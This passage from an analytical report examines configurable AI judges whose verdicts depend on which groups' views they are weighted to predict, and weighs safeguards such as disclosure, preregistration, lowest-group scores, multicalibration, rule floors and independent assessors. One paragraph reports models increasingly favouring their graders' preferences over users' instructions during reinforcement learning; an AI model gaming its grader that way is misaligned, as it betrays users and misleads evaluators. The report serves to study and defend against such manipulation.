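A reader can use this to estimate how much the reweighting could change a comment's score. The forum moved 25 percent of the weight from men to the other two groups. If the groups' ratings of a comment are at most 1 point apart, the move changes its score by at most 0.25. If the judge's estimates for all three groups were too high by the typical amount, the score would be too high by 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.155. A comment that scored 1.1 might therefore have stayed up if real players had rated it. The figure for non-binary players is uncertain because it comes from only 18 people.

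The last item on the list needs a definition of "tried". A sensible rule would count any panel whose verdicts someone at the company saw, including panels that differed only in the model or the wording of the prompt. Such settings could reverse the results of Cummins's simulations, so a company that counted only changes in the weights could leave out most of its attempts.

### Published juries, and a right to object

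In 2022, Gordon and colleagues proposed that any organisation using a jury-based classifier should disclose the jury's composition to the people with a stake in the classifier's decisions. They also wanted organisations to report accuracy separately for each group and to open a public sandbox, a copy of the jury-building interface where anyone could see how different juries would decide.

Unlike a written statement, a sandbox lets outsiders check the published weights. Suppose the forum's sandbox shows the group estimates and the panel score for any comment. If women would rate a comment 2 and the other groups would rate it 1, the panel score is 1 plus women's share of the weight, so it should be 1.4. A comment that only non-binary players would rate 2 should score 1.1. If the forum had secretly used its users' real shares, the scores would be 1.2 and 1.05. With three groups, two suitable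 comments are enough to work out every weight, and each further group takes one more comment.

This check can't show whether the forum runs the same judge in the sandbox and on the live site, so outsiders would also have to compare the sandbox's verdicts with real removals. It also can't show whether the group estimates match what real players think. And people who want to post abuse could keep rewording an insult in the sandbox until it scored 0.9.

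Gordon and colleagues hoped that publishing juries would start conversations about whose views a classifier should follow. They compared these conversations to a *Batson challenge*, in which one side in a US court case argues that the other removed potential jurors on impermissible grounds. The challenge is named after *Batson v. Kentucky*, a 1986 Supreme Court case about a prosecutor who had struck every Black person from the pool of potential jurors. The objecting side first points to facts that suggest discrimination. The other side must then give a neutral reason for the removals, and the judge decides whether that reason is genuine.

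The developer of the audited chatbot gave group C 5 percent of the weight, although C made up 20 percent of users. If the developer published its panel, a member of group C would have the facts needed to object, and the developer would respond with its stated reason, perhaps that C rarely uses the chatbot. But in the conversation Gordon and colleagues proposed, nobody has the job of deciding whether that was the real reason, or of ordering a new panel if it wasn't, and the company can simply end the conversation.

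The comparison is loose in other ways, some of which they acknowledge. In a US court no single person picks the jury, but jury learning lets an operator pick it alone. They suggest that having stakeholders argue over the jury's composition may sometimes be useful. A Batson challenge also concerns the removal of jurors, but an operator can shrink a group's influence without removing anyone, by adding seats for other groups, so a right to challenge panels would have to cover weights as well as exclusions.

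### What existing templates ask for

In *LLJ Cards*, Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) drew up 45 questions for people who use language models as judges. They complain that evaluators often omit the demographics of the people who labelled the data, and don't specify the model's own perspective. In several questions, they come close to asking about the target distribution: who the evaluation's intended audience is, how the task affects different populations, whose values the criteria embed, and how the user computes the final score. They also ask which models, prompts and configurations the user tested, and whether the user reported the results.

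An operator could answer all 45 questions without listing the groups and their weights. For example, "our users' values" would answer the question about values. The omission makes sense for an ordinary judge, whose operator usually hasn't chosen a target population and may not know what it is. For a configurable judge, one more question would fill the gap: "Whose judgments does the judge predict, and how much weight does each group get?"

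Pollsters have stricter rules, and in 2026 they extended them to AI. *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026), written by a task force of AAPOR, the American pollsters' association, contains a disclosure checklist with two tiers. The required tier covers what the AI did, whether and how people checked its work, and how many humans responded. The enhanced tier, for studies that others may want to reproduce, covers the model and its version, the prompts, settings such as the number of runs, known biases, and the reason for choosing that model. Researchers who can't answer an item have to explain why. In May 2026 the task force was building an online tool meant to let researchers complete the checklist in a few minutes.

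Rothschild and colleagues advise against reporting how many AI instances took part, because the number is ambiguous and reveals little about bias or data quality. Morris and colleagues similarly found that using ten times as many synthetic respondents barely reduced the error. The forum's disclosure therefore counts human raters and not simulated ones, since a figure like "10,000 simulated players" would sound impressive but mean almost nothing.

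AAPOR's members voted on new rules in May, according to its *Your Vote Matters* (2026). *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (AAPOR, 2026) now includes the required tier. The code also bars researchers from describing AI-generated data as a "poll" or "survey". The table compares the code's requirements with the 45 questions.

| Item | Chehbouni and colleagues | AAPOR's code |
|---|---|---|
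| Groups and weights | No | Population, weighting variables and their sources |
| Who chose them and why | Only the background of the people using the judge | Only the sponsor and the researchers |
| Human labels for each group | No | Subgroup sample sizes, within 30 days of a request |
| Error for each group | Asks about results that are not aggregated | No |
| How the operator combined views | Yes | Yes |
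| Other panels tried | Other models, prompts and configurations | No |

Of the two templates, the code requires researchers to describe the population and the weighting but not to list the alternatives they tried, although it forbids them from knowingly selecting methods that yield misleading conclusions. The 45 questions cover the alternatives but not the weighting.

Even the task force's own model statement for synthetic data omits the target distribution. It describes 500 synthetic responses meant to represent American adults by age, gender, education, race, party and region, but gives no shares or errors for any of these groups. It does warn that nobody can calculate a margin of error from synthetic responses, and it has a place for a link to validation work.

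The code covers opinion research, so the forum's moderation judge would fall outside it. A company that presented simulated approval as public opinion would be much closer to what the code covers. But the code binds only AAPOR's members, so other companies can ignore it.

### Two European laws

European law imposes similar duties on advertisers and online platforms, with authorities to enforce them. The European Union's regulation on political advertising, which has applied since October 10, 2025, restricts the use of personal data to target political adverts, among other things. Its preamble, in a text from the Council of the European Union, defines targeting to cover both addressing an advert to people and excluding them from its audience. A disclosure rule for judges should copy this definition, because leaving a group out of a panel can change the verdict as much as adding one. That is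 why the forum has an entry about under-18s.

The regulation also requires an official to respond, which the Batson comparison lacked. Anyone can report a possible breach. The authorities must deal with every report, and must do so without undue delay if it arrives in the month before the election it concerns. They can demand documents, publish the names of those responsible and order advertisers to stop. Fines for many breaches can reach 6 percent of annual worldwide turnover. Data protection authorities handle breaches of the targeting rules under their own scale of fines. Researchers get access to new data through advert libraries and formal requests, as Max van Drunen describes.

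The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, comes closer to AI judges because it covers *recommender systems*, the programs that choose which posts each user sees. Article 27, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires platforms to explain the main parameters of these systems in plain language in their terms and conditions, including the criteria that matter most in deciding what a user sees. The law firm Freshfields points out in *DSA decoded 10 algorithmic transparency under the DSA* that platforms don't have to describe every parameter.

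Suppose a platform ranked posts with a judge retuned to a hostile group. The judge's score would surely be a main parameter, so the platform would have to mention it. But it might try to comply by saying that it promotes posts with high "predicted quality", without saying whose idea of quality it predicts. It is unclear whether a regulator would accept that. Verfassungsblog (2023), a site about constitutional law, published an early warning that the value of Article 27 would depend on its interpretation. Platforms also have little reason to volunteer more. DSA Observatory's *The Regulation of Recommender Systems Under the DSA* makes the related point that user controls over rankings may not suit platforms' economic incentives.

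Both laws deal with who sees a message and why, but neither clearly requires a company to disclose whose approval its judge predicts. Requiring that disclosure would be a small extension of the platform rule, since a regulator could treat the target distribution as one of the main parameters.

### Which misuses disclosure would prevent

Disclosure should work best against an operator who presents one group's preferences as general agreement, because that misuse depends on hiding the weights. In the earlier example, a company got its 68 percent approval by giving group A 70 percent of the weight instead of its true 20 percent. A reader who saw the weights would know that the panel didn't represent the public.

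The reader still couldn't work out the public's true view from the weights alone. The panel would report 68 percent approval if 97 percent of group A and nobody in group B approved, or if 54 percent of A and everyone in B approved. Public approval would be 19 percent in the first case and 91 percent in the second. Once the company also publishes the group results, 80 and 40 percent, anyone can calculate the true figure of 48 percent or try other weights they consider fairer. Every disclosure should therefore include group results, even though templates tend to treat them as optional.

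Disclosure is less effective against an auditee that picks a favourable panel it can defend. Everyone can see that the chatbot's developer gave group C a quarter of its real share, and why, but they may disagree about whether the reason is a good one. A panel that matches every group's real share can still be skewed towards each group's more approving members, and a disclosure would expose this only if it explained how the developer chose raters within each group. A rule limited to "main parameters" might allow the developer to omit that explanation.

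The list of other panels could help an auditor a great deal if the company reports it honestly. An auditor who knew that a company had tried 20 panels could require stronger evidence for a pass. If the panels' errors were independent, keeping the overall chance of a false pass at 5 percent would require limiting each panel's chance to 1 − 0.95^(1/20), or about 0.26 percent. But unless someone can check the list, this rule rewards lying, because a company that admits to 20 tries faces a much harder test than one that made 20 and admits to one.

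Disclosure does very little against an operator who openly aims a judge at an extremist group. The owner of a racist forum could fill in every line of a disclosure form truthfully, give members 100 percent of the weight and explain that the judge reflects their values. Some users would see that as a reason to use it. China already imposes a standard on chatbots openly. Anyone can read its list of 31 risks, and the state still enforces it.

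Disclosure is more likely to undermine a narrow target if the operator wants to keep it secret. If disclosure were required, a company that had retuned its chatbot to the tastes of its founder and four colleagues would have to say so or lie. Customers and advertisers who learned of it could leave if they had an alternative.

### Raters in small groups

Disclosure can also put the people who supply the labels at risk. Developers who want a jury to represent harassed minorities may need to know raters' sexual orientation, for example, and publishing more about the panel makes its members easier to identify. Gordon and colleagues warn that attackers could recover such information from a model or by linking its data to other records.

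Small groups are the most exposed. Suppose the forum's 18 non-binary raters rate a comment 2.00 on average. The forum then recruits one more non-binary player and publishes a new average of 2.11. Anyone can calculate that the newcomer's rating was about 19 × 2.11 − 18 × 2.00 = 4.09, which on this scale must be a 4. Other members may well know who joined the panel that week.

The forum could add random noise to its published figures. This is the idea behind *differential privacy*, which Gordon and colleagues recommend exploring. The noise has to be large enough to hide any one person's answer. One person can change the average of 18 ratings by up to 4 / 18, or 0.22 points, but the average of 600 ratings by less than 0.01. To give non-binary raters the same protection as men, the forum would need to add about 33 times as much noise to the non-binary raters' figures. Those figures were already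 the least reliable, and the noise would make them even less so.

The forum could instead merge non-binary players into a larger group called "other", or withhold their results. Either choice would protect the raters but hide that only 18 people account for a tenth of the weight. A reasonable compromise might be to publish the weight and a range for the number of raters, such as "fewer than 25", and to release group averages only for large batches of comments.

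Sandboxes have the same problem. Gordon and colleagues' interface blocks groups with too few raters, which makes it harder to assemble a jury whose traits fit only one recognisable person and see that person's predicted opinions.

Advances in AI increase the privacy risk to raters. Rothschild and colleagues warn that AI tools may be able to identify people in supposedly anonymous data or infer traits they never disclosed. In its code, AAPOR now tells researchers to consider what readily available AI can do before they release information about participants. Raters should at least learn about the risk before they agree to take part. Gordon and colleagues suggest telling them that others may be able to recover their personal attributes.

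### Unread notices and unchecked claims

A disclosure is of little use if people don't see it. The Digital Services Act requires explanations in terms and conditions, which few people read. A disclosure in a press release can also fail to reach readers, as when Axios reported Aaru's simulated findings without their label.

Under AAPOR's code, researchers should make a reasonable effort to put the required information where readers can find it without following several links. The code's ban on calling simulated data a "poll" also helps, because a headline can use a different noun even when it has no room for a methods statement. If a client misrepresents the results, the researcher has to correct the error. If the client did so publicly, the correction has to appear in a public forum as similar as possible to the original one. Under a similar duty for AI judges, the company that ran the panel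 would have to correct its own marketing department's misrepresentations of the results.

The forum could print one line next to each removal notice: "Predicted rating of a panel of 40% women, 50% men and 10% non-binary players, not matched to our users." It could also link to the full tables. Most people would read only the line, but researchers and journalists could use the tables on their behalf.

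They would still have to decide whether to believe the tables. Wedgewood Polls gave FiftyPlusOne a plausible methodology statement for surveys that had never taken place. A company could just as easily invent the number of women who labelled its comments, or report an error of 0.15 when the real one was 0.50. Outsiders could test the reported error by asking some women to rate a sample of the same comments, but this would cost money and require the judge's estimates for comparison.

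An honest operator may not know the answers either, for example because it bought its judge from a vendor that doesn't reveal where the labels came from or when it last changed the model. Rothschild and colleagues advise researchers in this position to state what they don't know and why, and urge vendors to document their systems. An entry of "unknown" is useful in a disclosure because a buyer can compare it with what other vendors disclose.

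The number of panels tried is the hardest entry to check. A sandbox can reveal the weights of the panel in use, and new ratings can reveal the judge's errors, but neither can reveal a panel that a company tried and dropped. Only the company's own logs record that panel, and outsiders won't see those logs unless independent assessors have access to them.

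## Safeguards that go further than disclosure

A company can truthfully disclose its panel even if it chose that panel to get the verdict it wanted. Stronger safeguards limit the operator's choice of panel or reduce how much that choice affects the verdict. Nobody has tested these safeguards on a configurable judge either.

### Fixing the panel before the results

Researchers in medicine and psychology often preregister a study, recording the plan before they collect data so that they can't change it to suit the results. Cummins recommends something similar for synthetic respondents, with researchers stating before they generate any what the simulated sample is for, which human data they will compare it with and what counts as a good match. The operator of a judge could deposit the target distribution, the model version, the prompts and the pass mark with a third party before the judge scores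 anything.

This stops an auditee from running 20 panels and reporting only one, so the chance of a lucky pass in the earlier example stays at 5 percent instead of rising to 64 percent. It also stops a company from switching panels between announcements.

The obvious way to get around preregistration is to try the panels privately and register the one that scores best. An auditor can respond by testing only answers that the system produces after registration, so that a panel that passed by luck has to be lucky again. But the audited chatbot's panel of 65, 30 and 5 percent would score about 0.70 on new answers too, because it passes by giving little weight to a group that really does dislike the chatbot. Preregistration therefore works much better against lucky settings than against skewed weights.

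Developers can also train a system for a panel announced in advance. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) summarises earlier work with OpenAI in which models could increasingly favour their graders' preferences over users' instructions as reinforcement learning went on. An auditor could keep the panel secret and publish only a cryptographic fingerprint of the file describing it until the test is over. Anyone could later check that the file still matched the fingerprint. This works only if someone other than the auditee picks the panel.

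When a choice such as the model or the prompt has several reasonable options, Cummins suggests running all of them and plotting every result in what statisticians call a *specification curve*. In the repeat of the election-survey study, the best configuration had a correlation of 0.84 with the human pattern, but the median was 0.58. A vendor that had to publish the whole curve would find it hard to advertise only the 0.84.

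Preregistration would be a nuisance in everyday moderation. A forum may discover only after some bad verdicts that it has left out a group, and it should be free to fix that. A dated record of changes is probably enough there, with strict preregistration kept for audits and public claims.

### The lowest group score beside the average

Weights matter less if the operator also reports the score from the least satisfied group. In the audit example, the auditee raised the chatbot's average from 0.625 to 0.70 by moving weight from group C to group A, but group C's score stayed at 0.30.

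The average and the lowest score are the two ends of a family of measures that Sorensen and colleagues describe. If u_i is the rating from juror i and there are n jurors, the panel's score is

((1/n) Σ u_i^(1−α))^(1/(1−α))

When α is 0, this is the ordinary average. As α rises, low ratings count for more, and in the limit only the lowest one counts. (At α = 1 the formula is undefined, and the geometric mean replaces it.) The table applies the formula to the chatbot, assuming everyone in a group gives that group's average rating.

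| α | Real shares (50%, 30%, 20%) | Auditee's panel (65%, 30%, 5%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (average) | 0.625 | 0.700 | 0.075 |
| 1 | 0.588 | 0.681 | 0.093 |
| 2 | 0.544 | 0.656 | 0.112 |
| Infinite (lowest rating) | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0 |

Giving moderate priority to the worst-off makes the result more sensitive to the weights, because moving weight away from an unhappy group removes ratings that now count for more. The manipulation stops working only when the result depends entirely or almost entirely on the worst-off. An auditor who wants protection from skewed weights should therefore ask for the lowest score rather than a compromise between it and the average.

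Reporting every group's score also lets readers compare some models without choosing weights. Sorensen and colleagues use the economists' term *Pareto improvement* for a model that does at least as well as another on every objective and better on at least one. If each group's approval is one of the objectives, such a model scores at least as high as the other under any choice of weights. Many comparisons won't be that clear. For example, Democrats and Republicans disagreed about which of the two styles of answering political questions discussed earlier was more neutral, so neither style was a Pareto improvement over the other.

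This safeguard is most useful against false claims of general agreement. The claim that "68 percent of people approve" is much less persuasive next to "40 percent in the least approving group". The operator can no longer gain by changing the weights, but can still redraw the groups. Merging B and C into "everyone else" would raise the chatbot's lowest score from 0.30 to 0.45, and leaving C out would raise it to 0.55.

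Dividing people into too many groups is unfair to the auditee. Suppose ten groups all truly rate a chatbot 0.70, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The lowest estimate will then average about 0.62, and with 50 such groups about 0.59. The chatbot would look worse only because the auditor had measured more groups. Requiring a minimum number of raters for each group helps, but may exclude the minorities that the auditor most wants to hear from.

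Optimising the lowest score is also risky. If a group hostile to a minority is on the list, it may give a chatbot 0.1 for refusing to insult that minority, and a developer could then raise the lowest score only by pleasing that group. A low score should prompt people to ask why a group is unhappy, but it doesn't show that the group is right.

### Correcting errors across many groups

Group scores can also mislead because the judge is wrong about the groups. *Multicalibration*, a requirement that computer scientists introduced in 2018, addresses this problem. An ordinary calibrated judge can be right on average while making opposite errors about different kinds of item. Suppose a judge compares 1,000 pairs of answers and is always 70 percent confident that people prefer the first one. People prefer it in 700 pairs, so the judge is calibrated. But in the 500 pairs where the first answer is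 longer, people prefer it only 60 percent of the time, so the judge's confidence is 10 points too high. In the other 500, they prefer it 80 percent of the time, so its confidence is 10 points too low.

Multicalibration requires the judge's confidence to be about right within every group in a large collection, and the groups may overlap. Stradiotti and colleagues (2026), in *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge*, define it as follows. Let Y be 1 if people prefer the first answer and 0 if they prefer the second, and let f be the judge's confidence in the first. For every group g and every band of confidence b, such as 60 to 80 percent,

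|E[(Y − f) · 1_g · 1_b]| ≤ α τ_g

Here E is the average over all pairs. The indicator 1_g is 1 when a pair belongs to the group and 0 otherwise, and 1_b is defined the same way for the band. The tolerance α (unrelated to the α in the previous formula) sets how strict the requirement is. The term τ_g = √E[1_g · f(1 − f)] adjusts for the variation that chance would produce even with a perfect judge.

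In the example, the left side for pairs with a longer first answer is 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05, and τ_g is √(0.5 × 0.21), or about 0.32. With α = 0.05, the limit is 0.016, so the judge fails.

The same definition allows larger errors about small groups. With α = 0.05 and confidence fixed at 70 percent, the judge may be wrong by up to 3 points about a group that makes up half the pairs, and by up to 23 points about a group that makes up 1 percent. Stradiotti and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees weaken for rare groups, which is a serious limitation when the purpose is to protect a minority.

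The CallM method corrects an AI judge without retraining it. It uses human labels to learn where the judge is systematically overconfident or underconfident, based on the judge's stated confidence and a numerical summary of how the two answers being compared differ. Nobody has to identify the problem groups first. Its developers tested it on five datasets, with Meta's open-weight Muse-Glimmer-30B as the judge, and measured known biases towards an answer's position, its length, and models from the judge's own family.

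| Bias | Median reduction in error, CallM | Best median reduction by another method |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 64% | 36% |
| Length | 60% | 22% |
| Model family | 46% | 31% |

The corrected judge was also about 4.6 percentage points more accurate on average than the original. Naming the three biases reduced the remaining errors, by about a third on average for length. The correction needs many labels, though. The remaining position error was 2.8 percent on a dataset of 73,900 comparisons but 13.4 percent on one of 709.

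These groups are kinds of answer, so extending the correction to groups of raters would require a record of who supplied each label and enough labels from every group. If that worked, it would correct both the caricatures that persona prompting produces and the errors that cancel out in a national average.

But multicalibration corrects errors without deciding whose view should win. The panel that reported 68 percent approval had correct group estimates but skewed weights, so multicalibration would have changed nothing. The method also reproduces the opinions of whoever supplied the labels. If a hostile group supplied them, multicalibration would give that group a more accurate judge and remove the slight protection that low fidelity offers against narrow targeting.

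### Floors that no panel can override

A floor protects against the hostile group directly. The system checks each item against a fixed rule and rejects any that break it, whatever the panel thinks. Sorensen and colleagues favour models that people can adapt to many perspectives "within an acceptable range", and call for more discussion of where the bounds should be. Kirk and colleagues also argued in 2024 for limits on personalising language models. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, has had a similar structure since October 2026: models should serve what people value, but within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets.

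Most floors limit what a system may approve, but not what it may remove. If a moderation judge is calibrated to a hostile group, a ban on abuse would deal with the insults it leaves up, but protecting criticism of the group would require a second rule about what no panel may remove. The same rule could help with a small religious group whose judge removes complaints about its leaders.

Floors don't prevent false claims of general agreement, and they are easy to evade. People can reword an insult until it barely complies, and whoever runs the software can delete the rule.

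The harder problem is deciding who writes the rule. OpenAI writes its own, while in China the state does, and its list of 31 risks works as a very broad floor. Sorensen and colleagues suggest polling the public to find out which answers count as reasonable, and keeping those above a minimum level of support. If this were used as a floor with a minimum of 10 percent, abuse of a minority would pass wherever a tenth of people found it reasonable, while a harmless religious view shared by only 5 percent would not. A floor based on international human rights law, in line with the test for misuse that Ball and Hackemann propose, would depend less on current opinion, although lawyers also disagree about how to apply that law.

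A floor brings back one group's standard for everyone, at least for the items it covers. Even under a well-worded rule against incitement, a person or model has to recognise incitement, and a model will have learned to do so from particular raters. A broad floor can also defeat the purpose of a configurable judge. A ban on all slurs, for example, would stop an LGBTQ+ forum from allowing words that its members use about themselves.

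The best compromise is probably a narrow floor, with a public count of how often it overrules the panel. The choice of panel still matters if the floor changes one verdict in a thousand, but if it changes one in five, the people who wrote the floor are doing much of the judging.

### Giving the choice to someone else

If an outsider picks the panel, the party being audited can't choose a favourable one. The nearest existing arrangements are agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI made with independent assessors in late 2026, though these cover model safety, not whose approval counts.

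Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, would get employee-like access and publish its results. METR has six staff in Anthropic's offices, and Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). But Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

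OpenAI followed in November with four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, as listed in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table compares the redaction terms for three pieces of work. The terms come from METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Apollo's statement as quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

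| Assessment | What the company may redact or ask to redact | What the assessor may still disclose |
|---|---|---|
| METR's review of Anthropic's risk report | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended heavily on it |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Whether the restrictions affected its conclusions, and which requests for access OpenAI declined |
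| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | How the redactions affect its conclusions |

Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the unredacted findings. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

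Assessors can disagree with a company under such terms. METR accepted Anthropic's view that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Critics consider OpenAI's terms too restrictive. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), safety researchers said the programme fell far short of what the company had promised. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

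The assessors have some freedom to choose their methods. Transluce may run some of its own tools and evaluations, and METR will set its own priorities within the OpenAI training run it examines, according to the terms Mowshowitz quotes. Either could presumably bring its own AI judge. But Transluce will be reviewing OpenAI's own evaluations, and its published terms don't give it control over the judges used in them.

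Under an agreement about a configurable judge, the assessor would have to choose the groups and weights, pay real members of those groups to check the estimates, and read the logs of every panel the company had run. The company would also have to give up the right to redact the target distribution. Otherwise the distribution could count as non-public information, and an assessor who discovered that a panel had excluded a group might be unable to name the group.

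An auditee could still choose an assessor whose usual panels suit it. A regulator could prevent this by assigning assessors at random. Money and personal ties can also bias an assessor. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, and Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. However, OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part.

This safeguard moves the choice of who should count to someone with less to gain from the result, but even a fully independent assessor has opinions about that choice. The safeguard also costs too much for most small communities. A volunteer-run forum can't host six evaluators, and it has little need to if its verdicts affect only its own members.

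### Limiting access to the controls

A company that runs a configurable judge as an online service can decide who may retune it, and how far. It could check customers' identities, refuse to retune the judge to certain targets, and record every panel. The record would show how many panels were tried, which is the hardest entry to verify in any disclosure.

These limits are weak because people can build something similar themselves. In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) trained small add-ons for an openly available model with 7 billion parameters, each striking a different balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. They could reach new balances by blending two add-ons, without further training. On average, the blends came closer to a model trained directly for the new balance than the nearest existing add-on did. The method steers a chatbot towards qualities rather than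 populations, but it shows how little equipment steering requires. Tsoi and Dönmez warn that someone could use the same control to make outputs less safe.

Cheap labels make it easier still. A few hundred ratings may be enough to retune an open judge, and persona prompting needs none.

Access limits also conflict with openness about group results. If a service returns each group's estimate for each item, a customer can combine them with any weights in a spreadsheet, whatever the service's controls allow. Hiding the estimates would prevent this, but readers could no longer find the least satisfied group. Publishing only group averages over large batches avoids most of the conflict. Anyone could then recalculate a company's headline figure with fairer weights, but nobody could use the averages to moderate individual comments or train a chatbot.

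Researchers and small communities are the most likely to respect restrictions on recalibration, including harassed minorities that would have to ask a company for permission to be represented. Extremists can avoid the restrictions by using an open model. Restrictions are more useful in an audit, where the auditor can refuse any verdict that didn't come from an official judge with a complete log. Unless someone else chooses the panel, an auditee could still use a private copy of the judge to find a favourable panel, then run that panel once on the official judge.
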